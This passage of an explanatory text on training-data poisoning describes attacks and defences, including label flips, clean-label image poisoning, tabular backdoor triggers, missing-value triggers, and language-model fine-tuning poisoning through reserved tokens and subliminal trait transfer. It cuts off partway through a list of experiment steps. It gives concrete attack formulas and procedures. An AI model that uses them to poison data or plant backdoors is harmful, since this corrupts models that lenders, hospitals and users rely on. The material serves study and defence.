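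Computer programs have a much stricter format than emails, but this does not stop attackers either, who can start from a working program. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, studied detectors that security companies regularly retrain on newly collected files. They modified malicious Windows programs by adding material from harmless ones, either entries in the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses, or whole sections of a file. The programs remained valid and kept their malicious function.

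The changes were meant to make the files look harmless, so that the company would label them that way and train on them. The table shows how the detector performed on separate test files after such mislabelling.

| Additions to each file | Poison in the training data | Malware detected | False alarms on harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% |
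| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% |

The smallest change did the most damage, even with the least poison, and raised the share of missed malware from 5.3% to 14%. Performance remained stable when the company labelled the same files correctly as malware, so the damage came from the false labels. The disguise mattered only because it led to those labels.

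The detector ranked files by risk about as well after the attack as before. Its ROC AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, stayed at 0.992. However, the score above which it raises an alarm rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The researchers set this threshold to keep false alarms rare. High-scoring malware labelled "harmless" counts as a false alarm, which presumably pushed the threshold up. If so, a company could undo much of the damage by setting the threshold on a small set of files whose labels it has verified.

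Dolejš and colleagues tested a different defence, a filter made up of three models that use a file's bytes, its text and libraries, and its structure, respectively. The filter accepts a file automatically only if all three models agree. It stopped 95.6% of the files with eight imports and eight sections, and the structural model alone stopped 94.2%. The filter kept 84.5% of the clean files, so the other 15.5% would need manual analysis or be lost.

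The 95.6% applies to the most heavily altered files, which did less damage than those with two added imports. The researchers say the structural model also detects import changes well, but they did not measure how the detector performs after filtering. They call the study, which used a subset of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, preliminary. A real attacker could repeat the attack at every retraining.

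### Searching for the most harmful plausible errors

Ordinary data errors can have a similar effect if they occur in the wrong places. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a tool that searches for the worst realistic errors in a training table. It considers missing values, wrong labels, and selection bias, where some kinds of record never enter the table.

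The search again has two levels. The upper level chooses which fields determine where errors occur. It tries each field alone, keeps the most harmful choices, and extends them with a second field, then a third, until the damage stops growing. For each choice, the lower level tunes settings such as the age range affected and the probability of an error. SAVAGE tests every candidate by corrupting the data, running the entire pipeline, including any automatic data cleaning, and measuring the resulting model. It needs no gradients, so it also works on pipelines that the methods of Jagielski and colleagues do not work on.

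The user can cap the share of corrupted records and exclude implausible errors. For the lender, the most harmful error identified by SAVAGE might be missing repayment values for most borrowers under 30 who did not repay. Zhu and colleagues report that corrupting about 5% of the data in such patterns severely reduced performance, far more than random errors did. The affected methods included data cleaning and techniques for making models fairer.

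Such an attack is hard to recognise by its pattern, because genuine gaps have patterns too. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. In 91% of these columns, they could use the other fields to predict with high accuracy which values were missing. A check that flagged every systematic gap would therefore raise false alarms constantly.

Selection bias is even harder to detect, because format and range checks test only the records they receive. If someone deletes the records of young borrowers who did not repay, every remaining record is valid and true. The lender would have to compare the table with another source, such as its list of signed contracts, to notice the missing records.

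## False labels and copied records that change chosen predictions

An attacker often has to poison several percent of the training data to lower a model's overall accuracy. Changing the decision about one applicant may take only a single record with a false label, which passes the range check because "yes" and "no" are both permitted labels.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Suppose the lender decides each application by finding the five most similar past loans and taking the majority of their labels. For one applicant, all five have the label "no", so the lender refuses. If every label in the table has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three of these five are wrong is

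10 · 0.03³ · 0.97² + 5 · 0.03⁴ · 0.97 + 0.03⁵ = 0.00026

or about 1 in 3,900. An attacker who can edit the table simply changes three of the five labels to "yes". Three chosen errors among 1,000 records always change this decision, while thirty random errors almost never do.

Most models draw on more than five records, so the attacker usually has to change more labels. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, estimated this number for linear classifiers. They assumed that the attacker can change only labels, and knows that the model is linear but not how the developer trains it. They looked for the smallest number of changes after which some linear classifier fits every label and gives the target the attacker's label. They proved that finding this number is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every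 dataset. Their tool computes lower and upper bounds instead.

To compute the upper bound, the tool adds copies of the target with the attacker's label, using one more copy than there are training records. It trains a classifier on the original records and the copies, then counts the original records that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who changed exactly those records' labels would have a dataset that this classifier fits perfectly.

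In a collection of handwritten digits, relabelling two training images from "0" to "4" was enough to get one test image of a 0 classified as a 4. The average upper bound on the number of labels that must be changed to alter a prediction was 11 of 1,404 for this dataset, about 2,500 of 80,136 for a table of census records, and about 3,500 of 11,200 for a table of loan applicants.

The high figure for loans includes all the records that the linear classifier would get wrong anyway, which an attacker has no need to change, so it does not show that loan decisions are hard to attack. An older method, which uses the model and its loss function, found a set of labels to change for 60% of the loan applicants, with an average of 42 labels per set. This is fewer than the average lower bound of 111, so the lower bound does not guarantee safety.

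Changing the labels does not always work, because the developer's training may produce a different classifier from the one the tool found. With the labels from the upper bound, the developer's classifier gave the chosen prediction in 93% of the loan cases but only 17% of the digit cases. With the labels from the older method, it did so in 46% of the loan cases.

Gupta and colleagues also changed two and four times as many labels as the upper bound, choosing the extra ones at random. On the census data, the extra errors made the attack easier to notice because accuracy fell sharply, but they did not make the target's prediction more likely to change.

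### Copies of one record in a table model

An attacker who can add whole records can add one with the target's exact feature values and a false label. Alparslan tested this on two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, which their developers had pretrained on many artificial tables. The lender gives the model labelled rows from its own table, called the context, along with a new row, and the model predicts the new row's label in a single pass. The context serves as the training set, so a false row can affect the next prediction.

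The attacker needs to know the target's values and be able to write to the table, but does not need to know anything about the model. For example, an employee who records repayments and also applies for a loan could copy their own application into the table as a past loan with the label "yes".

The experiment used 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical inputs. The context held at most 2,400 rows. For each of 1,480 target rows, Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target that had the wrong label. In a control test, he put correctly labelled copies in the same places, so any difference had to come from the label. He counted only targets the model had predicted correctly before the attack, about 1,300 for each foundation model.

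He also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows: a random forest, CatBoost and a logistic regression. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and CatBoost builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The table shows the share of correct predictions that became wrong, averaged over the datasets.

| Copies with the wrong label | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
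|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

Copies with the correct label turned only one correct prediction into a wrong one across all models and all numbers of copies. A single such copy corrected 79% of TabICL's errors and 84% of TabPFN's. The damage therefore came from the wrong label rather than from the copying.

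The foundation models' average ROC AUC on the other test rows changed by at most 0.001, so overall performance did not reveal the attack.

The result for the random forest follows from how it works. Each of its 100 trees trains on n rows drawn at random, with repeats, from the n rows available. The chance that a particular row is among them is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 63%

Each tree keeps splitting the data until every final group contains only one label. The target has the same values as its copy, so it always lands in the same group. Every tree that includes the copy therefore votes for the wrong label, unless the table also contains a genuine row with identical values. On average, 63 of the 100 trees include the copy, a clear majority. The 16 targets whose predictions did not change after a single copy was added all had such a duplicate.

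A logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the rows, with no separate group for the target, so one row among 2,400 hardly changes the weights. A single copy changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.003. But logistic regression was also the least accurate of the five models before the attack, with an average ROC AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN.

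TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote of the context rows. When one copy changed the prediction, it received 31% of the weight on average, which is not a majority, but it also raised the combined weight of the genuine rows with the wrong label from 11% to 45%. Three copies held 72% of the weight by themselves.

TabICL first represents each row as a list of numbers. A copy moved the target's representation towards the wrong class. Before the attack, about one of the 25 genuine rows nearest to the target had that class's label. After a successful attack with one copy, about 21 did.

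The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. One copy changed every prediction by both foundation models on a dataset of ozone levels, but none on a dataset of pulsars. On puma8NH, a dataset of simulated robot-arm movements, three copies changed 12% of TabICL's predictions and all of TabPFN's. Alparslan chose datasets on which the two foundation models perform well, so the figures do not give a general rate for tabular data or show which kind of model is safest.

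### Checking for duplicates

The simplest defence compares each new row with the context before the model makes a prediction, and raises an alarm if a context row has exactly the same input values. This check needs no model or threshold, and it found every inserted copy in Alparslan's experiment.

On clean data, the check raised an alarm for about 2% of test rows on average. The rate was below 3% on 27 of the 30 datasets, but it reached 9% on a dataset of spam emails, 19% on one of wines and 29% on one of mammograms, where genuine rows often have identical values. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine a prediction, but it does not prove that an attack took place.

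The lender could reduce false alarms by reacting only when matching rows have different labels. On clean data, this would have removed all alarms except those on the mammograms. But it would miss most attacks, because only 17 of the 1,480 targets had a genuine duplicate whose label would differ from the false copy's.

The check has to run at prediction time because the lender does not know in advance whom an attacker will target. Searching the training set for repeated rows would find a copied record only if the set contained at least two identical copies of it. A lender with a conventional model would need to keep the training records and compare every new application with them.

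Alparslan warns that the check would miss a row that resembles the target but isn't identical. For example, the attacker could enter an income of 42,001 instead of 42,000. The lender could extend the check to incomes within 500 of the applicant's, but would then flag more genuine borrowers with similar details. The study tested only exact copies, so it does not show how often near copies would succeed.

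An attacker may also delete the copy once the model has made its prediction. Alparslan therefore recommends restricting write access to the table and logging the context behind every prediction, so that investigators can find deleted rows in the log.

### Clean-label attacks on images

The lender could stop all the attacks described so far in this section by verifying every label against its bank records. A clean-label attack would still work, because its labels are correct. Some clean-label attacks plant a backdoor, but others change a single prediction and need no trigger.

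These attacks usually target neural networks that classify images. The last layer of such a network assigns a class from the image's features, and two images that look completely different to a person can have almost the same features. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) describes an attack that exploits this, called feature collision.

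Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and searches for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the fish, so reducing it gives the last layer similar inputs for the two images. The second term is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the original dog, so reducing it keeps x looking like a dog to a person. β sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, a reviewer may notice the changes, and if it is too large, the features of x stay far from those of the fish.

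The search starts with x = b and repeats two steps:

1. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the first term. Call the result x̂ and the step size λ.
2. Pull the image back towards the dog, so that the new x is (x̂ + λβ · b) / (1 + λβ).

If λβ is 0.25, for example, each new pixel is 80% of x̂ and 20% of the original dog.

A reviewer correctly labels the finished image "dog". During training, the last layer has to place the image on the dog side of the decision boundary. The fish has nearly the same features, so it can end up on that side too, although nobody has altered it or added it to the training data.

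This needs many inputs. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the features. The loan table has only three inputs, so a record close to the target in the model's features will usually also look like the target to a person.

In the 2018 experiment, Shafahi and colleagues took an existing network, InceptionV3, and trained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They added one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. It also succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 of its 255 brightness levels.

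The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network's parameters. The last layer also had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image perfectly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained all the layers of a smaller network, because the earlier layers learned to distinguish it from the target. They then used 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. This attack succeeded in about 60% of trials where the goal was to make the network classify a bird as a dog. Quiring and Rieck later used image scaling to hide such blending.

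### Clean-label attacks today

Later attacks work better against networks trained on larger datasets. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, so that the target lies near their centre. Another method, gradient matching, does not try to match features. As Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, explain, it chooses small pixel changes so that

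average gradient of the poisoned images ≈ gradient of the target with the attacker's label

Each training step on the correctly labelled poison then changes the parameters much as a step on the mislabelled target would. Only some poisoned images do this well. Yang and colleagues studied 500 images made by gradient matching for a network trained from scratch, and found that about 8% were responsible for the attack's success.

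In the most recent comparison, *SAGE* (2026), Han, Atefi and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, changing each pixel by at most 8, 16 or 22 brightness levels. Without a defence, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials, gradient matching in 75–100% and feature collision in only 15–35%. One likely reason for feature collision's low success rate is that a last layer cannot fit 50,000 images as closely as it could fit 1,801.

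A range check cannot detect changes of this size, because every altered pixel still has a normal brightness. Human review does not help much either. In a test cited by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels.

The researchers also tested defences that compare images with one another. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) introduced one that removes an image if most of its neighbours in feature space have a different label. EPIC, by Yang and colleagues, removes images whose gradients are unlike those of the rest of their class. Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they seem, and the researchers discarded the 1,000 ranked lowest.

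The paper's method, SAGE, starts with 22 expert-checked images, made up of two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. It compares each remaining image with these 22 and removes it if the two poisons account for at least half of the total similarity weight. The table gives the results for changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

| Defence | Feature collision succeeds | Bullseye polytope succeeds | Gradient matching succeeds | Images removed |
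|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 5% | 769–897 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 0% | 10% | 225–363 |
| EPIC | 0% | 15% | 5% | 9,190–20,174 |
| Meta-Sift | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1,000 |

Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so a five-point difference is a single trial. The defences differ much more in how many images they remove. Against gradient matching, SAGE and EPIC had the same success rate, but EPIC discarded about 40% of the training set and SAGE less than 2%.

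In every CIFAR-10 test, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, but between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were harmless. It lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 points, with the largest drop in networks trained from scratch. It also depends on someone finding two poisoned images first, which is difficult if trained annotators miss most of them.

The attacks were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. With 250 poisoned images and changes of up to 8 brightness levels, bullseye polytope succeeded in 30% of trials without a defence. SAGE removed only about half of the poisoned images, but this reduced the success rate to 10%.

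## Backdoor triggers made of permitted values

A copied or clean-label record changes the prediction for an input the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor works on any input the attacker can add the trigger to, but the trigger has to appear repeatedly during training.

### Rare combinations of common values

Suppose half of the lender's 1,000 borrowers repaid. Of all the loans, 20% were for cars, 10% went to people who stated an income of exactly 40,000, and 5% went to people aged 30. If these values are independent, the share of records with all three is

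0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1%, which is one record in the table. That borrower did not repay. An attacker now adds ten invented records with the same three values and the label "yes", so α is about 1%.

| Records with | Genuine records | Share labelled "yes" before | Share labelled "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose "car" | 200 | 50% | 52% |
| Income 40,000 | 100 | 50% | 55% |
| Age 30 | 50 | 50% | 58% |
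| All three | 1 | 0% | 91% |

If the model predicts "yes" for the combination, its loss falls on ten records and rises on one, so training favours that prediction. Each value alone is still a weak signal, and most applicants who share one or two of the values get the same decision as before. A test on genuine loans would hardly reveal the backdoor because only about one test case in 1,000 contains the trigger.

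The backdoor works only if the model is flexible enough to treat the combination of values separately. A decision tree can split the records by purpose, then income, then age. The lender's logistic regression has one weight for age and one for income, so it cannot raise the score at age 30 without also changing it at 29 and 31.

In real tables, columns are often related, so a combination may be more or less common than the product suggests. Pleiter and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the training data and avoids combinations that occur naturally, because accidental activations might draw attention.

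A validator cannot reject every combination of values not already in the table. The lender's limits allow about 664 million different records and the table contains 1,000, so such a rule would reject almost every new applicant's record.

### Triggers outside the normal range

Pleiter and colleagues posted their study in 2023 and published a revised version in 2026. They attacked five models trained on four large tables, which cover forest types (CovType), particle collisions (HIGGS), loans (LOAN) and astronomical objects (SDSS). TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer are neural networks built on the transformer design. XGBoost combines decision trees, and DeepFM is a different type of neural network.

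Their out-of-range trigger sets a feature to a value 10% beyond its range in the data:

trigger value = max + 0.1 × (max − min)

They inserted this value into some training records and gave them the target label. With 3% poison, a trigger in a single feature, even the least suitable one, succeeded almost every time in all but one combination of model and dataset. In most cases 0.5% was enough. SAINT was harder to attack on CovType and SDSS. On CovType, even 1% poison did not reliably raise the success rate of a single-feature trigger above 99%. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed in any experiment.

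The choice of feature mattered when there was very little poison, and one feature could need at least twenty times as much poison as another. Features with evenly spread values made weaker triggers than features whose values clustered in a narrow band. One likely reason is that a value just past the end of an evenly filled range still has many genuine values close to it.

A range check rejects these triggers if its limits match the range of the data. If incomes in the lender's table range from 0 to 300,000, the trigger value is 330,000. An upper limit of 300,000 would reject it, but the lender's actual limit of 500,000 would not.

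Even a much more extreme trigger can pass a loose limit. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) sets the trigger features ten standard deviations above their averages. If the lender's incomes average 45,000 with a standard deviation of 30,000, the trigger income would be 345,000, which the limit also permits.

Nassiri and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which read labelled rows at prediction time, on two datasets of network traffic. Ten poisoned rows out of 2,000 made the models classify 96–100% of malicious traffic with the trigger as harmless. When the researchers relabelled malicious rows without adding a trigger, accuracy on one dataset stayed above 99% even with 10% of the labels corrupted. The model can learn a trigger because it is a consistent pattern, whereas scattered false labels mostly contradict the genuine rows around them.

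The lender should run the same range check on new applications as on training records. An insider might add out-of-range records to the database after validation, but the backdoor would be useless if the validator rejected every application containing the trigger.

### Triggers inside the range

Pleiter and colleagues built an in-range trigger by setting three features to their most common values. Every value passes a range check, and only the combination is unusual. The attack was close to 100% successful in most cases, but needed a poisoning rate of up to 3%. The model has to learn to respond to the combination but not to the individual values, which also occur in many genuine records.

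The two clear exceptions were SAINT on SDSS, which averaged a 90% success rate with 3% poison, and DeepFM on LOAN, where the rate varied between 81% and 99% across five runs at the same poisoning share. The high success rate on HIGGS was only partly due to the poison, because the three common values already led a clean model to predict the target class in most cases.

An attacker could probably use less poison by choosing a permitted but very rare value, such as an income of exactly 500,000, because few genuine records would contradict the false label.

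A range check therefore mostly makes the attack harder, and how much harder depends on what other defences the attacker has to avoid. If it is the only defence, moving the trigger from just outside the limit to the limit itself probably adds little difficulty. If the lender also uses an outlier filter, the attacker has reason to choose common values, and may then need several times as much poisoned data.

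Pleiter and colleagues also tried a clean-label version, in which they added the trigger only to records that already had the target label. On HIGGS and LOAN, this took about twice as much poison as the version with false labels. For TabNet on CovType, it took 121 records instead of 37. These tests used a single out-of-range value as the trigger, because the researchers wanted to change one aspect of the attack at a time. The results therefore do not show how well a trigger works when its values are in range and the labels are correct.

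### Spectral signatures and fine-pruning

Since range checks accept these triggers, Pleiter and colleagues tested defences that examine the trained model. Spectral signatures look for poisoned records in the model's internal activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its prediction. They applied the method to TabNet in three steps:

1. Train the model and record the 64 activations that enter its last layer for each training record.
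2. Find the direction in which these lists of 64 numbers vary most.
3. Score each record by how strongly its activations point in that direction, and look for a separate group of scores.

The method relies on the trigger producing a similar internal signal in every poisoned record, even when the records otherwise have little in common. The developer can then remove the suspicious group and retrain the model. The method requires access to the training records, so it is of little use to a company that buys a finished model from the attacker.

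Poisoned and clean records had clearly different scores in most tests. The scores overlapped for the in-range trigger on HIGGS, probably because the clean model already associated those values with the target class. On CovType, the poisoned records were less distinct with the in-range trigger than with the out-of-range trigger, but the researchers could still tell them apart from the clean records.

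The researchers then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker used the most common values among records of the target class, rather than in the whole table, so that poisoned records would resemble genuine ones more closely. Spectral signatures mostly failed to separate poisoned from genuine records. On CovType, some separation remained, but one class without any poison showed a similar pattern, so a defender who did not know the target could have removed the wrong records.

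Fine-pruning tries to repair the model instead of the data. The developer removes neurons that respond weakly to clean records, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then trains the remaining network on clean data. Pleiter and colleagues tested it on FT-Transformer with a single-feature trigger and CovType:

| Stage | Accuracy on clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 95.4% | 99.7% |
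| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After further training on clean data | 92.1% | 4.2% |

The repair lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and used 20,000 clean records, a fifth of them for validation. The researchers had to remove half of the output neurons in the network's feed-forward layers. Accuracy fell steadily during pruning, but the attack success rate did not begin to fall until about 20% of the neurons had been removed. The researchers could see when the backdoor had disappeared because they knew the trigger. Without that knowledge, a real defender has no clear point at which to stop pruning.

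Another approach is to search the model for the trigger by trying many values of each feature. This works poorly on tables because a single important feature can change most predictions even in a clean model. On CovType, for instance, high values of elevation consistently made the clean model predict one class. The search is more likely to pick out such a feature than a trigger spread across several columns.

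### Triggers that include categories

Pleiter's triggers use only numerical features. An attacker cannot shift the purpose "car" by a small amount, and a one-hot code with two purposes would break a structural rule. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) avoids this problem by converting categories into numbers while designing the attack and converting them back before releasing the data.

The number for each category depends on how often it occurs. If c is the category's count and c_max is the count of the most common category, then

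r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Suppose the lender's table has 300 car loans, 50 furniture loans and 40 wedding loans. The most common purpose, "car", becomes 0, "furniture" becomes 250/299 = 0.836 and "wedding" becomes 260/299 = 0.870. Adding 0.03 to "furniture" gives 0.866, which rounds to the nearest valid number, 0.870, and so becomes "wedding". If two categories have the same count, the method adds a small offset to one so that each category has its own number.

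The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on the converted table and select records that do not have the target label.
2. Search for one list of changes, δ, that makes the model predict the target label when added to these records. The search also penalises results far from each feature's most common value.
3. Add δ to a random part of the training records. If a value leaves the range found in the data, move it back to the nearest limit.
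4. Give these records the target label and convert the categories back to words.

Applying the same change to every record still produces different values. A δ that adds five years turns 34 into 39 and 52 into 57, so a validator has no fixed combination to find. The third step, which moves values back to the limit, is the same projection that the attacks on regression use.

Some records might still fail a complete validator. The method rounds categories to valid values but does not require ages to remain whole numbers, although an attacker could easily add that requirement. CovType stores its soil types and wilderness areas as 44 yes-or-no columns. The attack appears to treat these as separate features, so it may produce records with two soil types, which a rule allowing only one per record would reject.

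Tajalli and colleagues tested the attack on CovType, HIGGS, and tables of census records (Adult), bank marketing and credit card fraud. With 1% poison, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases, and accuracy on clean data stayed about the same. They compared the attack with Pleiter's in-range trigger and a trigger made of random permitted values in about 8% of the features. The attacks differed most on the two smallest tables, and the results for those tables with 2% poison are shown here.

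| Table | Trigger | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Most common values | 15% | 17% | 2% | 19% |
| Adult | Random permitted values | 87% | 88% | 53% | 100% |
| Adult | CatBack | 100% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | Most common values | 29% | 78% | 24% | 99% |
| Bank marketing | Random permitted values | 96% | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | CatBack | 100% | 100% | 88% | 97% |

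On the other three tables, all three triggers succeeded more than 93% of the time with every model.

The most common values may have worked poorly as a trigger on Adult because many genuine records already contained the combination. For example, most people in that table have no capital gains and no capital losses. If three values occurred independently in 90%, 90% and 45% of records, about 36% of genuine records would contain the full trigger. With 2% poison, these genuine records would outnumber the poisoned ones by about 18 to 1, so the model would learn mostly from their true labels. Random permitted values are less likely to have this problem, and they needed no optimisation.

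CatBack's success rates do not measure the backdoor's effect alone, because the attack's search chooses changes that already push a clean model towards the target label. Some of the altered inputs might have succeeded without any poison.

The attacker does not need to know which model the developer will train. Tajalli and colleagues computed the changes with TabNet and used them against XGBoost with similar success. They also uploaded poisoned tables to Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that trains models automatically. The attack succeeded in about 97–100% of cases, and the service gave no warning about the data. When the attacker could see only 10% of the data, the success rate stayed above 99% on the three largest tables but fell to 52–83% on the bank table.

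### Defences against CatBack

Tajalli and colleagues tested spectral signatures under conditions that favoured the defender, who knew how many records were poisoned and removed 1.5 times that many. The defence still failed in more than 75% of cases, though it mostly worked on the bank table. Two other methods, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, raised no alarm in any test. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change that moves inputs into one class, and Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between a network's activations.

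Ordinary outlier filters did no better. Isolation Forest found none of the 520 poisoned records in Adult and none of the 9,296 in CovType. DBSCAN, which treats records outside dense groups as outliers, flagged 18% of the poisoned records in Adult but 56% of the genuine ones. The poisoned records may have looked more typical than the genuine ones because the attack shifts them towards common values.

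Fine-pruning had mixed results, although the paper's abstract lists it among the defences that failed. After the researchers pruned 90% of the neurons and retrained FT-Transformer, the attack success rate fell to 0.15% on the credit card table with no loss of accuracy. It fell to about 25% on Adult and 23% on the bank table, where accuracy dropped by more than five points. On CovType, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. Against SAINT, it still succeeded at least 65% of the time on every table.

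Retraining on changed data also weakened the backdoor in some models. The researchers shifted the values in a quarter of the columns, in a quarter of the training records and all the test records, and then retrained the models. The attack's success rate against TabNet fell to 19% on Adult and 24% on CovType, but against SAINT it stayed above 90% on both datasets. Regular retraining might therefore remove some backdoors by chance, but developers cannot rely on it.

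### Missing values as a trigger

If the model also learns from which values are missing, a pattern of missing values can act as a trigger without any unusual value. The lender can reject incomplete applications, but hospitals cannot require complete records, because staff in an emergency do not measure everything every hour.

In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used this gap to attack models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of American hospital records. For each patient, the models received 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, for each of the first 48 hours, or 48 × 17 = 816 cells. On average, 57% of a record's cells are empty.

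The usual preparation fills an empty cell with the patient's previous measurement, or with a standard value if there is none. It also creates a mask, a second table with a 1 for every measured cell and a 0 for every filled one. The mask can improve predictions because it lets the model distinguish real measurements from filled values.

Joe and colleagues used one mask as the trigger. To give a patient's record this mask, the attacker deletes measurements where the mask has a 0 and enters values where it has a 1. The entered values follow the hospital's filling rule, so they look normal. The attacker then reverses the label. A validator that allows blanks and checks the range of every other cell would accept the altered record.

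A random mask might look suspicious because genuine gaps follow the routines of a hospital ward. The researchers therefore trained a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild examples) on genuine masks and used it to generate new ones. The generated masks were measurably closer to genuine masks than random ones were, but the researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice them.

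The attack reached 98% success on a linear model with a poisoning rate of 0.4%. An earlier attack that altered the measurements themselves needed 3% for the same result. The linear model could probably learn the trigger because each of the 816 mask entries has its own weight, and many small weights can add up to a strong signal. Attacks on three kinds of neural network also worked. At a poisoning rate of 2%, all four models ranked patients with the trigger less accurately than random guessing, while their performance on clean records fell only slightly.

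The attacker could also target one group of patients. Joe and colleagues reversed the labels only for people who weighed more than 80 kilograms, but at first the trigger affected lighter patients too. The researchers then added the trigger to some lighter patients' records without changing the labels, which taught the models to ignore it for that group. This made the attack more selective, although it worked less well on some of the models.

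Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is difficult if the developer does not give the mask to the model, but the model would then lose any useful information in the pattern of missing measurements. A developer could instead supply a coarser summary, such as how often staff measured each patient's blood pressure. This would leave the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, but Joe and colleagues did not test whether it would stop the attack.

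## Language-model training data that passes format rules

A language model learns in two main stages. Pretraining uses a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of prompts with the answers the model should learn to give. Suppose the lender fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions. As with emails, the format rules permit almost any text.

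### Rules for text records

Fine-tuning records are often formatted as JSON. A record contains a list of messages, each with a role and text. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user and assistant.

The validator rejects truncated files, messages without text and records without an answer. It checks that each role is permitted, and can require that the user and the assistant take turns and that the assistant comes last. If the lender always uses the same system message, the validator can reject any other text there, so that a contractor who supplies records cannot hide a trigger in it.

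Length limits catch empty answers and also limit how much a single record can influence training. Many training programs average the loss over all tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), so a long answer counts for more than a short one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are poisoned, with answers of 10,000 tokens each, while genuine answers average 200. The attacker supplies 1% of the records but 100,000 of the 298,000 tokens, or 34%. A limit of 500 tokens per answer would reduce this to 5,000 of 203,000, or 2.5%. If the program shortens long texts instead of rejecting them, reviewers should read the shortened version, just as they should look at scaled-down images.

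A list of permitted characters blocks the invisible and look-alike characters that can serve as triggers. The validator must also check for reserved tokens, which chat models use to mark where a message begins and who wrote it. An attacker might type the text of one of these tokens inside a user's message. If the tokenizer converts that text into the reserved token, the model trains on an extra message that the role check did not cover. The validator can reject such messages, or the developer can make the tokenizer treat typed markers as ordinary text.

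These benefits are inferred from how training software works, not from recorded attacks. Like the rules for tables, none of these rules checks what a record means, so the answer "You can repay early without a fee" passes even if the lender charges one.

Even a list of words can follow a format rule and still carry meaning. In one task in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a model with a trait linked to lions produced lists of names. After an ordinary filter, "lionel" still had a frequency of 7.9% and "leo" 6.0%. A second filter, in which a language model judged the names, removed both.

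### Subliminal learning from number sequences

Numbers leave much less room for such hints, so they are a stricter test of format and range rules. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A student model trained on data generated by a teacher model acquires a trait of the teacher, even though the data have nothing to do with that trait.

A replication from September 2026, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), reused the original code. The experiment has five steps:

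1. Instruct a model to love a certain animal. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue 30,000 short number sequences with up to ten more numbers each.
3. Remove every answer that breaks the format rule.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

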